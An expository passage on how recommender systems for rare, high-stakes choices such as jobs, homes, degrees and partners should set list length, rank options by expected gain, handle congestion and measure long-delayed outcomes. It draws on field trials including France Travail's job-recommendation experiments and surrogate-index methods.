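*The choice overload effect in online recommender systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant field trial for recommenders, which involved 1.6 million shoppers on the Chinese retailer Alibaba's sites. The researchers varied the number of products in a message to people who had asked about an item without buying it. People were most likely to buy when the message showed that item and one alternative, and less likely when it showed two or three alternatives. Up to 64% of the decline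 came from people who never clicked on anything. The decline was larger for expensive goods, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*. However, these shoppers had already found something they liked, and the trial measured sales rather than buyers' satisfaction.

### What carries over to rare decisions

Three of the four conditions that Chernev and colleagues link to choice overload are common in rare decisions. Degrees and pensions are hard to compare, the task is difficult, and first-time choosers often don't know what they want. The fourth, a desire to minimize effort, is usually missing because people deliberate at length over big decisions.

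Other differences make the jam study a poor guide. A shopper who leaves without jam loses almost nothing, while someone who puts off joining a pension loses contributions. A house hunter can spread 24 viewings over several months. Homes and degrees also differ much more in value than jams do, so leaving out the best one matters more. An operator should therefore take the risk of overload seriously, but the jam result is no reason to think that six is the right number of options.

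*Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* reports an experiment in which people who could choose from 4 or 16 mental health exercises seemed more likely to do one, and were more satisfied with their decision, than people offered only one. Even a very accurate recommender may need to show a few alternatives before people trust its first choice.

### Pension and health-plan menus

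The best-known pension study (Iyengar and others, 2004) covered about 800,000 employees whose retirement plans offered 2 to 59 funds. Misuraca and colleagues report that participation was highest in plans with fewer than ten funds and lowest in those with 59. But this is a correlation, and employers that offer 59 funds may differ from others in many ways. Participation rates also don't show whether the people who joined chose a suitable fund.

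Health insurance provides better evidence. Abaluck and Gruber (2022), in *When Less is More*, studied school employees in Oregon, where the state negotiated prices for a set of plans and each school district chose which to offer. Until 2011, a district could offer at most four plans. The state then lifted the limit, and the average rose from 3.5 to 5.4. Because prices were the same across the state, Abaluck and Gruber could separate the effect of offering more plans from the effect of competition on prices.

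Employees chose badly even from short menus. Fewer than half picked the plan that would cost them the least in premiums and medical bills combined, and the average employee could have saved more than $500 a year. Abaluck and Gruber estimate that the increase from 3.5 to 5.4 plans raised an employee's yearly costs by $157.

The cause was that the extra plans were worse, not that people were overloaded. Abaluck and Gruber estimated how people choose with each number of plans from two to seven, then applied each pattern to the same set of menus. Average yearly costs were $2,785 with the two-plan pattern and $2,790 with the seven-plan pattern, with no trend in between, so people with seven plans were no worse at choosing. District managers had tended to leave out expensive plans, and when they started including them, some employees picked those plans.

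Suppose six plans cost a typical employee $2,400, $2,500, $2,600, $2,900, $3,100 and $3,300 a year. People who choose without regard to total cost pay an average of $2,800. If a manager removes the three most expensive plans, they pay an average of $2,500. If the manager removes three at random, they still pay $2,800 on average. Abaluck and Gruber had found in earlier work that removing plans at random doesn't help.

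A well-chosen short menu helped people more than better information did. *Improving the Quality of Choices in Health Insurance Markets* (2018), an earlier account of the Oregon research, reports that decision-support software had little effect on plan choices in a randomised trial. Existing customers make little use of new information because they tend to stay in their plan or move to a very similar one, but removing a plan from the menu prevents everyone from choosing it.

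A short menu can hurt people with unusual needs, but this effect was small in Oregon. Even in a simulation with much more varied plans, employees would have had to be ten times more sensitive to medical bills for the benefits of variety to outweigh the harm from expensive plans. Microeconomic Insights' *Should There Be Vertical Choice in Health Insurance Markets?* describes a study of the same market that concludes the average consumer would be better off with a single level of coverage.

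The main comparison was between plans from one insurer that differed mostly in their financial terms, so people largely agreed, or should have agreed, about which were better. The same is roughly true of pension funds that track the same index but charge different fees. It is much less true of homes, degrees and partners, where an option that is bad for the average person may be the best one for somebody. Who shortens the list also matters. Oregon's benefit managers worked for the employer, but an operator that earns commission might remove the cheap plans.

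### Experiments with potential partners

Results for dating also conflict. In 2017, the communication researchers Jonathan D'Angelo and Catalina Toma reported that, a week after choosing a partner from dating profiles, people who had chosen from 24 were less satisfied with their choice than people who had chosen from 6. People who had chosen from 24 and could change their minds were the least satisfied. This fits the idea that other possibilities make it harder to settle on one, which would be a reason not to keep showing alternatives to someone who has just made a choice.

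Junwen Hu and David Markowitz of Michigan State University found the opposite. In the first of their two experiments, 193 single adults saw either 6 or 31 profiles. Those who saw 31 felt more compatible with the person they chose and were keener to pursue a relationship, according to Global Dating Insights' *Larger Number of Dating Options May Increase Commitment, Study Finds*. PsyPost's *More choices on dating apps actually increase commitment, new study suggests* reports no evidence that more profiles made people too picky.

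None of these experiments followed couples into a relationship, and they used few profiles. *Mate Choice Plurality, Choice Overload, and Singlehood* cites an average of 140 potential partners a day for daily Tinder users. The experiments also leave out the other person's decision, which affects the best list length even without choice overload.

Jung, Lim and colleagues ran a randomised trial with both men and women on a dating app, which was South Korean according to Fox School of Business' *The Secret To Making Matches in Two-Sided Markets*. They varied how many candidates people could see and select. Raising the limit for men produced the most selections, but raising it for women produced the most matches, possibly because women selected fewer people and so their selections limited the number of matches. An operator that judged the trial by engagement would have raised the limit for men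 and got fewer matches than it could have.

### Short lists when both sides choose

In a two-sided market, longer lists give each user more people to choose from, but also give those people more alternatives to her. *Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yıldırım, 2017) calls these the choice effect and the competition effect. In its model, each person meets $N$ candidates and can make an offer to one. Two people match only if they choose each other, and anyone who doesn't match stays alone.

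Suppose people's ratings of candidates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and staying alone is worth 0 to everyone. With six candidates each, a woman's favourite man is worth 6/7 to her on average, but he also has six candidates and chooses her with probability 1/6. Her expected result is $\frac{6}{7}\times\frac{1}{6} \approx 0.14$. With one candidate each, the man she meets is worth only 0.5 to her on average, but he always chooses her, so her expected result is 0.5.

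People who are happy alone need more choice. If staying alone is worth 0.8 to everyone, most candidates aren't worth an offer, and by the same calculation it's best to show each person seven candidates. Halaburda and colleagues show that a service with short lists can therefore charge more than one with unlimited choice and still attract people who badly want a match. They note that eHarmony limited its users' choice and charged about 25% more than Match. The price difference fits their model but doesn't prove it, since eHarmony also claimed a better matching algorithm. They apply the same reasoning to headhunters and estate agents.

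The benefit depends on shortening the lists on both sides, so an ordinary A/B test can give the wrong answer. In the example with six candidates each, suppose the operator shows one woman a single candidate and changes nothing for anyone else. Her expected result falls from 0.14 to $0.5 \times \frac{1}{6} = 0.08$, because the man she sees still has six candidates. The operator would conclude that short lists are harmful, although giving everyone one candidate would raise the result to 0.5. The operator should instead vary list length between whole cities or other groups whose members rarely meet each other.

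*Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2021) studies which kinds of people a platform should introduce to each other. In its model, users can turn down a candidate and wait for another, but may leave the platform before meeting one. Showing everyone the most desirable candidates can backfire, because people reject others who would have suited them while they wait. The paper describes a design that divides the market into separate groups, each with only one type of person on one side. This sharply restricts choice, but it always achieves at least a quarter of the greatest possible welfare, and it often did substantially better in simulations. Its advantage over random meetings was largest when tastes differed widely or people had little time to search.

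How short the lists can be depends on how many chances people need in order to find a match at all. Aguiar and Hong (2026), in *The Attention Cost of Stable Matching*, calculate this for a large market with equal numbers on each side and independent tastes. They count only pairs who would both accept each other, and require the result to be stable, meaning that no two people would rather be with each other than with what they have. To leave only a share $\varepsilon$ of people unmatched, each person needs an average of

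$$d = \frac{\ln^2(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\varepsilon}$$

mutual opportunities. That is about 6 to match 90% of people and 21 to match 99%. Without the stability requirement, about 5 would be enough for 99%.

These totals cover a whole search. If one profile in ten leads to mutual interest, 21 opportunities require about 210 profiles, which an operator could show a few at a time. Better selection reduces the number needed. Aguiar and Hong replayed data from a speed-dating study and treated every date as acceptable to both people. When they created opportunities in the order of people's preferences, an average of 3.65 per person on the proposing side was enough to match everyone on the smaller side. The same number of random opportunities matched 86%.

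More opportunities always help in this model, but in the example from Halaburda and colleagues the best number was one. The results differ because Aguiar and Hong's procedure lets people who are turned down try their next choice, while Halaburda and colleagues allow only one offer. Short lists therefore matter most when each attempt takes a lot of time or rules out others, as with a serious job application or an offer on a house.

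The lists also shouldn't all contain the same people. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (2026) reports that on the dating service CoupLink, spreading attention away from the most popular users produced more effective dates than a recommender that ranked candidates for each user separately.

### Setting the length and checking it

No study gives a number that an operator can copy, but the evidence suggests how to find one.

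1. Remove the options that almost nobody should choose, such as a pension fund that matches another but charges more. Base this on costs and outcomes, not popularity, and let users search the full catalogue.
2. Estimate what each further option adds, and stop when that is less than the cost of looking at it. For the user who inspects everything in the earlier example, the limit is nine. The list can be shorter if the recommender knows the user well, and should be longer and more varied if it doesn't.
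3. Allow for rejection. Five applications with a 30% chance each leave 17% of people with nothing, and ten leave 3%. (The real risk is higher if the same weakness puts off every employer or university.)
4. In a two-sided market, set the lengths for both sides together, and check how many mutual opportunities a typical user gets over the whole search.
5. Test at least three lengths, because two can't reveal a peak between them. Judge them by the value of what users end up with, minus the cost of searching, and look at different kinds of user separately. In the field experiment in *Choice Overload and the Long Tail*, a shorter menu helped some customers and deprived others of niche options they wanted.

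A list is probably too long if fewer people open any option when the list grows, or if they mostly take whatever is at the top, even when the operator shuffles the order. In a two-sided market, another sign is that a growing share of messages or applications get no answer. The list is probably too short if users keep choosing options they had to find on their own, or if people end up with nothing while suitable places stay empty, as in Chile's school admissions.

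Time on the service doesn't help to tell whether someone was shown too many options or too few, because people spend longer in both cases, either comparing the options or looking for others.

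## Ranking by expected gain: the case of job recommendations

After deciding how many jobs to show, an operator must choose which ones. A list is of little use to a job seeker who doesn't want the jobs on it or won't get any of them. The expected-surplus index scores each job by its value to her, her chance of getting it and the effort of applying.

*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* reports the most complete field test of such an index. The researchers worked with France Travail, the French public employment service. They derived the index from a model of job search, built recommenders that approximate it, and compared them with existing recommenders in two randomised experiments.

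### What a vacancy is worth to a job seeker

In the model, a job seeker comes across vacancies one at a time and decides whether to apply to each. A job gives her a yearly utility of $U+\varepsilon$, where $U$ is the part a recommender could predict and $\varepsilon$ is the part only she can see. An application takes effort $k$ and succeeds with probability $p$. A rejection hurts her by $R$.

Let $V$ be the value to her of carrying on searching, $r$ the rate at which she discounts the future, and $q$ the rate at which jobs end. Getting the job improves her position by $(U+\varepsilon-rV)/(r+q)$, so she should apply if

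$$p\,\frac{U+\varepsilon-rV}{r+q} > k+(1-p)R.$$

Multiplying by $r+q$ and dividing by $p$ turns this into a minimum for the job's utility:

$$U+\varepsilon > U^*(p) = rV-\bar R+\frac{\bar k+\bar R}{p},$$

where $\bar k=(r+q)k$ and $\bar R=(r+q)R$. The minimum $U^*(p)$ is her reservation utility. It rises as the chance of success falls, because she has to make more failed applications for every one that works. The surplus of a vacancy is $\Delta = U-U^*(p)$.

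The recommender can't see $\varepsilon$, so it has to average over the values $\varepsilon$ might take. She applies only when $\Delta+\varepsilon$ is positive, and she gains only if the employer then hires her. If $\varepsilon$ follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly fat tails) with scale $\sigma$, showing her the vacancy is worth

$$\Gamma = p\,\sigma\ln\left(1+e^{\Delta/\sigma}\right).$$

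The researchers prove that sorting by this index gives the best possible list for any given length, as long as the job seeker doesn't change her standards because of the recommendations.

Suppose that $\sigma = 1$ and that the reservation utility is $0.2/p$. Three jobs then compare as follows.

| Job | Utility $U$ | Chance of success $p$ | Surplus $\Delta$ | Chance that she applies | Chance of a hire | Index $\Gamma$ |
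|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.75 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Ranking by utility or by predicted applications puts A first. Ranking by the chance of success puts C first. The index puts B first and A last, because A attracts applications that rarely succeed.

Ranking by predicted hires (the chance that she applies times the chance that she succeeds) gives the same order as the index here, but it can go wrong because it treats a job she would love and a job she would tolerate as equal successes. For example, a job D with $U = 3$ and $p = 0.35$ would have a 0.32 chance of a hire, the same as B's to two decimal places, but an index of 0.88 against B's 0.52.

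Weitzman's rule for opening boxes would put A first, since A has the largest surplus, but it assumes that she can go on to the other boxes. Leaving aside job C and the random part of utility, suppose she can apply to one job, wait for an answer and then apply to the other. Starting with A is then worth 0.37 and starting with B is worth 0.35. If the list has room for only one job, B is worth 0.30 and A only 0.10. The index is therefore the right way to choose jobs for a short list. Weitzman's rule can then help her decide which to try first, provided the other jobs don't disappear while she waits.

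### Two rankings that rarely agreed

The researchers started with two recommenders. One copied the employment service's method, which scores each vacancy by how well it fits the search criteria that people state when they register. Occupation and skills carry two-thirds of the weight, and the wage carries less than 7%. The other was a neural network trained on 66,914 past hires to score the vacancy a person got above the alternatives. The researchers treated the criteria score as a rough signal of utility and the network's score as a rough signal of the chance of success.

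The two rankings have little in common. For job seekers in transport and logistics, the vacancy with the highest hiring score came 2,027th on average out of 18,873 in the criteria ranking, and the vacancy that best fitted the criteria came 4,403rd by hiring score. The median chance of success was about 6% for the top vacancy by hiring score and 2% for the top vacancy by criteria.

In March 2022 the researchers invited 102,314 job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region by email, and 18,947 enrolled. Each saw ten vacancies from one of five rankings: the criteria ranking, the hiring ranking, or one of three mixtures of the two. For the half-and-half mixture, the researchers took vacancies that did well on either score, kept the half with the better hiring scores, and sorted that half by the criteria.

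People clicked on about 4.2% of the vacancies from the criteria ranking. The hiring ranking raised this by 0.46 percentage points and the half-and-half mixture by 0.64. The researchers took this as evidence that people respond best when a list reflects both their wishes and their chances of being hired. But the mixture beat the hiring ranking by only 0.18 points, less than the standard error of either estimate (about 0.21 points), so the result mainly shows that the criteria ranking was the weakest. Applications differed even less between the rankings, and only three people got a job from the lists.

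### The second experiment

For the next round, the researchers built a ranking trained to predict applications and a combined ranking, VADORE.2, which predicts hires partly from predicted applications and the fit with each stated criterion. They also tried an equal mix of the combined ranking and the criteria, and a second hiring ranking that used a more standard machine-learning method. In June 2023 they invited 150,000 people, and 30,973 enrolled.

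The table compares the six rankings. Extra clicks and applications are relative to the criteria ranking, per 1,000 vacancies shown. Hires and modelled welfare are per 10,000.

| Ranking | Extra clicks | Extra applications | Hires | Modelled welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated criteria | – | – | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Hires, neural network | 7.5 | 0.9 (not significant) | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Hires, standard method | 10.0 | 2.2 | 1.43 | 0.83 |
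| Applications | 12.8 | 3.8 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Combined (VADORE.2) | 11.7 | 2.9 | 0.42 | 1.22 |
| Combined, mixed with criteria | 11.4 | 2.2 | 1.48 | 0.99 |
| Best possible by the index | – | – | – | 1.35 |

The combined ranking and the application ranking each drew roughly twice as many applications as the criteria ranking. These gains are large, given that people applied to fewer than 6 in every 1,000 of the vacancies they were shown.

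There were too few hires to show which ranking is best. The figures imply only about thirty among 309,730 recommendations, with about four from the combined ranking and about ten from the application ranking, although each served the same number of people. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the combined ranking, which had the highest modelled welfare, showed no measurable gain in actual hires. Only the mixture of the combined ranking with the criteria improved on the criteria ranking by a margin that was significant even at the loose 10% level.

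To get the welfare figures, the researchers estimated each person's chance $p_a$ of applying to each vacancy and the chance $p$ that the application would succeed. They then calculated $-p\ln(1-p_a)$, which equals the index when $\sigma = 1$. By this measure, the criteria ranking achieves 24% of the best possible result and the combined ranking 91%. The two hiring rankings use different methods but score almost the same, which suggests that the choice of target mattered more than the technique.

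### Why ranking by applications nearly worked

The application ranking achieves 83% of the best possible welfare, which is better than some might expect from a recommender trained on behaviour. The inversion problem exists in theory, but the researchers conclude that it made only a modest difference here.

One reason is that French job seekers considered their chances of success when deciding whether to apply. Because the researchers assigned the rankings at random, they could estimate how each score affected applications. A fall in the chance of success from 6% to 2% discouraged applications as much as a drop of 0.5 to 0.8 points in the criteria score, which runs from 0 to 1. Predicted applications therefore already contained a good deal of information about success.

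This depends on applications taking some effort. In the example with three jobs, raising the reservation utility from $0.2/p$ to $0.3/p$ lowers A's surplus to 0 and B's to 0.4, and ranking by applications then correctly puts B first. Lowering the effort has the opposite effect, since people can apply for more jobs they are unlikely to get. A job site that introduces one-click applications will collect more application data, but each application will be weaker evidence of whether the job was worth recommending.

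Low application rates also make ranking by predicted hires almost the same as ranking by the index. The index equals predicted hires multiplied by $-\ln(1-p_a)/p_a$, the average surplus when she applies. This factor stays close to 1.003 at the application rates in the experiment. It rises to 1.6 at an application rate of 65% and 2.7 at 92%, so an operator whose users pursue most of what they see can't leave it out.

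### How far to trust the welfare measure

The measure uses workers' application decisions as evidence of what is good for them. It also relies on workers knowing their chances of getting a job, but the Chilean families choosing schools did not know their chances of admission. Suppose a job seeker believes her chance of getting job A is 40% when it is really 10%. She then applies 92% of the time instead of 73%, and an operator that infers the index from her applications gets 0.26 for A, about twice the correct figure. The recommender therefore overrates the job and shows similar jobs to her and to people like her.

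Even a worker who judges her chances of being hired perfectly may misjudge how good the job will be. The experiments recorded clicks, applications and hires, but not wages, how long people stayed or whether they were glad they took the job. "Welfare" here means what people expected when they applied.

The estimates are also less secure than they look. The researchers predicted which applications would succeed from the scores of several rankings, and only the combined ranking's score was a significant predictor. The combined ranking therefore does well partly because the measure relies on the same score the ranking uses to choose vacancies. The application ranking has the same advantage on predicted applications. The published margins of error are narrow, but they leave out uncertainty in the fitted equations, and the equation for success is based on about thirty hires.

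Finally, people who expect better recommendations become choosier, which reduces the benefit. To correct for this approximately, the researchers multiply the estimated gain by $(r+q)/(r+q+h)$, where $r$ is the discount rate, $q$ is the share of jobs that end each year, and $h$ is the yearly rate at which a job seeker finds work through the list. With $r = 0.05$, $q = 0.2$ and $h = 1$, a fifth of the gain remains. Because the factor is always positive, the correction never turns a gain into a loss.

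The criteria ranking still did worst on clicks, applications and every part of the model. The combined ranking beat the application ranking by about 9%, but on a measure that favours both, and it isn't safe to treat that lead as established.

### Do job recommendations get people into work?

Neither French experiment had a group that received no recommendations, so neither can show whether any of the lists helped people find work. Other trials included such a group.

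In an early experiment, described in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019) invited 300 job seekers to a computer room for twelve weekly sessions. After three weeks, they changed the search page for half of the participants to show vacancies in occupations related to the one they were looking for. Those people considered a wider range of jobs and got more interviews. The effect was strongest for people who had been searching narrowly and had been out of work for a few months. Interviews are a closer measure of finding a job than clicks are, but many interviews don't lead to a job.

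The largest French trial recommended employers instead of vacancies. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues followed about 800,000 job seekers from late 2019 in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (2024). Two-thirds of them received emails naming a few local firms that were likely to hire, whether or not the firms had advertised. Naming a firm in an email raised the recipient's chance of joining it by 18%. Yet over the next four months the emails had no significant effect on whether people found work at all. Hiring on short-term contracts rose by 1%, a result that chance would produce about one time in eleven.

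The two results are consistent because so few people acted on the advice. Behaghel and colleagues estimate that recommending a firm raised the share of people who applied to it by about one percentage point, and that one in 143 of the extra applications succeeded. If 10,000 people each received eight recommendations, they would send about 800 more applications and get about six more jobs. The firms were still well chosen, since an application to a recommended firm was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one to an average firm on the service's list of likely recruiters.

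*How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) reports a trial that added recommendations to Sweden's largest online job board. The trial covered 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. The recommender learned only from clicks. It suggested vacancies that people with similar click histories had looked at, and its objective did not include whether users got jobs. Users who saw recommendations had 0.7% higher employment over the following six months, a small but statistically significant effect.

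The clearest employment gain in these trials came from targeting clicks, which theory ranks among the worst objectives. The Swedish trial didn't compare clicks with any other objective, so it doesn't show that they are a good one. But the gain suggests that a recommender can help simply by showing people vacancies they would have missed. Job seekers on a public job board also have little reason to click on vacancies for fun, so their clicks probably carry more information than clicks on a news feed.

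Recommending a vacancy raised the chance that the user later worked there by 10%, but much of this came at the expense of other suitable vacancies. Counting those as well, the net increase was 2%. (These are preliminary figures. Elsewhere Le Barbanchon and colleagues give 0.6% for overall employment and 5% for work at the recommended employer.)

Some people may benefit much more than average. Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025), in *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience*, tested 1,264 job seekers in Zurich on twelve skills and abilities, such as memory and stress tolerance. One group then received suggestions based on these results, another received suggestions based on their last job, and a third received none. Both kinds of advice shortened unemployment by less than a week on average over eight months, a difference that was not statistically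 significant.

The advice based on skills helped much more when people's last job had suited them badly and they had spent less than four years in it. They were unemployed for about 1.4 months less than similar people without suggestions, who averaged 5.5 months. This makes sense, since they had little experience to lose by changing occupation. But there were only 112 such people across the three groups. Among people with little experience whose last job had suited them well, suggestions based on that job seemed to lengthen unemployment by 1.4 months, but this result was not statistically significant after correcting for testing several groups.

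Bächli and colleagues also found that neither kind of advice changed the total number of vacancies people clicked on. The advice based on skills led people to look at jobs that fitted their abilities better, but an operator that only counted clicks would have concluded that it had no effect.

### When everyone gets the same advice

The index scores each vacancy for one person at a time. It treats the person's chance of success as fixed, but that chance depends on how many other people the recommender sends to the same employer. The resulting loss is called congestion.

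Suppose ten job seekers are looking at two vacancies. Everyone values job X at 10 and job Y at 8, and each employer hires one applicant at random. In the past each job drew two applicants, so the recommender puts the chance of success at 50% for both. It calculates an expected gain of 5 for X and 4 for Y, and recommends X to all ten people. Each person then has a 10% chance, so the expected gain is 1 instead of the predicted 5, and Y stays empty. If the recommender sends five people to each job, both employers hire someone, and the average gain is 1.8.

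A small trial can miss the competition that recommendations create among job seekers. If only one of ten job seekers receives the advice, her chances are about as good as the recommender predicts. She may also take a job that someone in the comparison group would have got. The comparison then counts the same job twice, as a gain for people with recommendations and as a loss for people without, although total employment hasn't changed. Behaghel and colleagues cite a Danish study by Altmann and others in which advice helped job seekers find work, but caused considerable displacement when most people in a local labour market received it.

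To limit congestion, an operator has to choose all the recommendations together. In their trial, Behaghel and colleagues assumed that each extra applicant adds less to a firm's hiring than the one before, then chose the probabilities of recommending each firm to each person that maximised total expected employment. This sent more people to firms with many expected hires and fewer to distant occupations. An operator that already has index scores can instead cap how often each vacancy appears and look for the assignment with the highest total score.

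It is unclear how much congestion matters in practice. The French estimates suggest that applications succeed less often at firms that receive more of them, but they are imprecise. In Sweden, Le Barbanchon and colleagues randomised vacancies as well as users and left some local markets out of the trial. They found very little congestion, but the recommendations raised applications to the recommended jobs by only about 9%. The effect on hiring was larger for vacancies that attracted fewer clicks from other users, as one would expect if congestion matters. Designers would have to give congestion much more weight if most people followed the recommender's advice.

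### Homes, degrees and partners

The formula carries over to other rare decisions, but the French researchers' way of estimating its terms mostly does not. They could infer what people valued from thousands of applications, whereas a home buyer makes only a few offers and a student may apply once. For these decisions, a recommender has to estimate an option's value from what people say they want beforehand and from how similar people fared later.

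A home buyer partly controls her chance of success, because she can offer more. Suppose a house is worth €320,000 to her. An offer of €300,000 has a 30% chance of success and an expected gain of €6,000, while €310,000 has a 70% chance and an expected gain of €7,000. The recommender should score each house at the best offer she could make, then subtract the cost of viewings and surveys. Congestion is also most severe with homes, since sending more buyers to the same house may only raise its price.

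Students usually send several applications at once, so the recommender has to score whole sets of applications. Suppose courses X and Y are each worth 10 to a student and each give her a 50% chance of admission, but they use the same exam, so she will get into both or neither. Course Z is worth 5 and gives her a 90% chance regardless of the exam result. Scored separately, X and Y get 5 each and Z gets 4.5. But applying to X and Y has an expected value of 5, while applying to X and Z has an expected value of 5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 7.25. Success should also mean finishing the course, since getting a place and dropping out may be worse than not getting a place.

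For partners, the index has to include both people's gains. The French model leaves out the employer's welfare, which is defensible for an employment service but not for a dating service, where the other party is also a user. Suppose a woman could be introduced to either of two men, and each introduction has a 20% chance that both people accept. The first match would be worth 8 to her and 1 to him, and the second would be worth 5 to each. Ranking by her expected gain alone favours the first match, by 1.6 to 1.0, but ranking by the couple's combined expected gain favours the second, by 2.0 to 1.8.

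Rejection also probably hurts more in dating than in a job search, and it affects the formula much more when the chance of success is low. Adding 0.1 to $\bar R$ raises the reservation utility by 0.1 if that chance is 50%, but by 0.9 if it is 10%. A dating service that ignores the pain of rejection will recommend too many people who are unlikely to reply.

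## What to measure when the outcome is years away

The expected-surplus index requires an estimate of what each option is worth to the person who takes it. The French researchers could count clicks, applications and hires, but someone who took a job from their lists in June 2023 may not know for years whether she chose well. An operator can't leave its ranking unchanged until then, so it has to measure something it can observe sooner and know how far to trust that measure.

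### Why late outcomes are hard to learn from

If a property portal judges its ranker by how buyers feel after five years, and waits for those results before each improvement, it gets four attempts in twenty years. Most online companies get feedback much faster. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of experts from 15 platforms, says a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

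Conditions also change before the results arrive. A buyer whose five-year result we measure today borrowed at the interest rates of five years ago, and a degree that served the class of 2020 well may be a poor choice for someone starting now.

Each result covers only the option the person took. Suppose a recommender suggests engineering only to students with strong maths grades, and 85% of them graduate. The operator still doesn't know how weaker students would have done, or whether the strong ones would have been better off in economics. It can learn some of this by randomizing the order of options with almost equal scores. Users lose little, and the operator can then compare outcomes between similar people who were shown different options first.

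Censoring is another problem, because people who found a match and people who gave up both disappear from the operator's records. The operator can write to them later, but the people who reply may not be typical. In the following invented case, two rankers have each served 1,000 people.

| | Ranker A | Ranker B |
|---|---|---|
| Well-matched users | 600 | 500 |
| Replies from them | 60 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
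| Disappointed users | 400 | 500 |
| Replies from them | 120 (30%) | 25 (5%) |
| Well matched, among those who reply | 33% | 67% |
| Well matched, in truth | 60% | 50% |

Ranker A is better, but the survey makes B look twice as good. A's disappointed users are still searching and read the service's emails, so they are more likely to answer, while B's have given up and deleted the app. A bigger survey would give a more precise estimate with the same bias. The true share for A could be anything from 6% to 88%, judging from its replies alone.

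The operator can correct for this by following up with a random sample of the people who didn't reply. If it picks 400 of them from each group and pays to reach them all, it will find that about 66% of A's and 49% of B's were well matched. Weighting these together with the original replies gives 60% and 50%, and the difference has a standard error of about 3 points. The 800 interviews are expensive, but the number needn't grow with the number of users.

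Short experiments have a related bias because they oversample very active users and can miss anyone who isn't active during the test, as Sigerson and colleagues note. A dating app that measures only the people still active in week four leaves out everyone who met someone in week two and stopped using the app.

### Predicting the outcome from early measurements

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several early measurements, called surrogates, into one prediction of a late outcome. The method needs an older dataset that records people's backgrounds, early measurements and late outcomes, and a newer experiment that has produced early measurements but no late outcomes yet.

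1. In the older data, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements and background.
2. Use the model to predict the outcome of each person in the experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Compare the average index in the two arms of the experiment.

Suppose a degree recommender is meant to increase the share of its users who graduate. In older data, 80% of students who passed their first-year exams graduated, compared with 40% of those who failed. In an experiment, a new ranking raises the share who pass from 60% to 70%. The predicted graduation rate then rises from 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64% to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68%. This gives an estimated effect of 4 percentage points, several years before the actual graduation rates are known.

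The estimate is correct under three conditions:

- Unconfoundedness: which ranking people saw was random, or as good as random once one allows for their background.
- Surrogacy: among people with the same background and early measurements, the ranking they saw tells us nothing more about their outcome. In the example, a student who passes is as likely to graduate under the new ranking as under the old one.
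- Comparability: the early measurements predict the outcome in the experiment just as they did in the older data.

A randomised experiment guarantees unconfoundedness. The operator has to argue that surrogacy and comparability hold, because it can't detect a violation of either from the two data sets until the late outcomes arrive.

Surrogacy fails if the ranking affects graduation in a way that exams don't capture, such as by changing whether students make friends on the course. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that it can also fail without such an effect, when the early and late outcomes share hidden causes. For example, conscientious students tend both to pass exams and to graduate. If the new ranking raises the pass rate without making anyone more conscientious, the older data will overstate how much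 the extra passes raise the graduation rate.

### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial at the Riverside site had given 4,405 people access to the programme and kept 1,040 out of it. Researchers followed both groups for nine years (36 quarters). Over that time, the programme raised the share of people in work in an average quarter by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

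Athey and colleagues then pretended not to know the later Riverside results. They fitted the prediction model on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, using early employment, earnings and welfare payments, and applied it to Riverside. The table compares the index with the assumption that the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of early data | If the effect so far continues | Surrogate index |
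|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| Actual effect over 36 quarters | 6.4 | 6.4 |

With a year and a half of data, the simple method was wrong by almost a factor of two, and the index was nearly right. The Riverside programme urged people to take any job they could find, so its effect was large at first and then faded. The index used data from the other sites to account for how weakly an early job predicts later employment. But with only three months of data, the index missed most of the effect.

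The result is impressive but less secure than it looks. The first six quarters make up a sixth of the 36-quarter average that the index had to predict. The early measurements and the outcome are also both measures of employment, whereas a dating service has no early measurement as close to a couple's happiness in year nine. Using the full data, Athey and colleagues found that comparability didn't hold exactly. With six quarters of early data, similar people did slightly worse in Riverside than elsewhere. Nearly all of the estimate's precision comes from the assumptions. The same data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points without the surrogacy assumption, or from −7.6 to +19.4 points without comparability.

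Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a public library of surrogates that have matched long-run results in several studies. A job recommender could start with the surrogates they used, which were six quarters of employment and earnings. Researchers would first have to follow home buyers or couples for years to find similar surrogates for housing or dating recommenders.

Companies have had good results over shorter horizons. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to decide which subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get discounts. From the first month on, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Choosing discounts based on the first one to six months of revenue didn't detectably beat existing practice.

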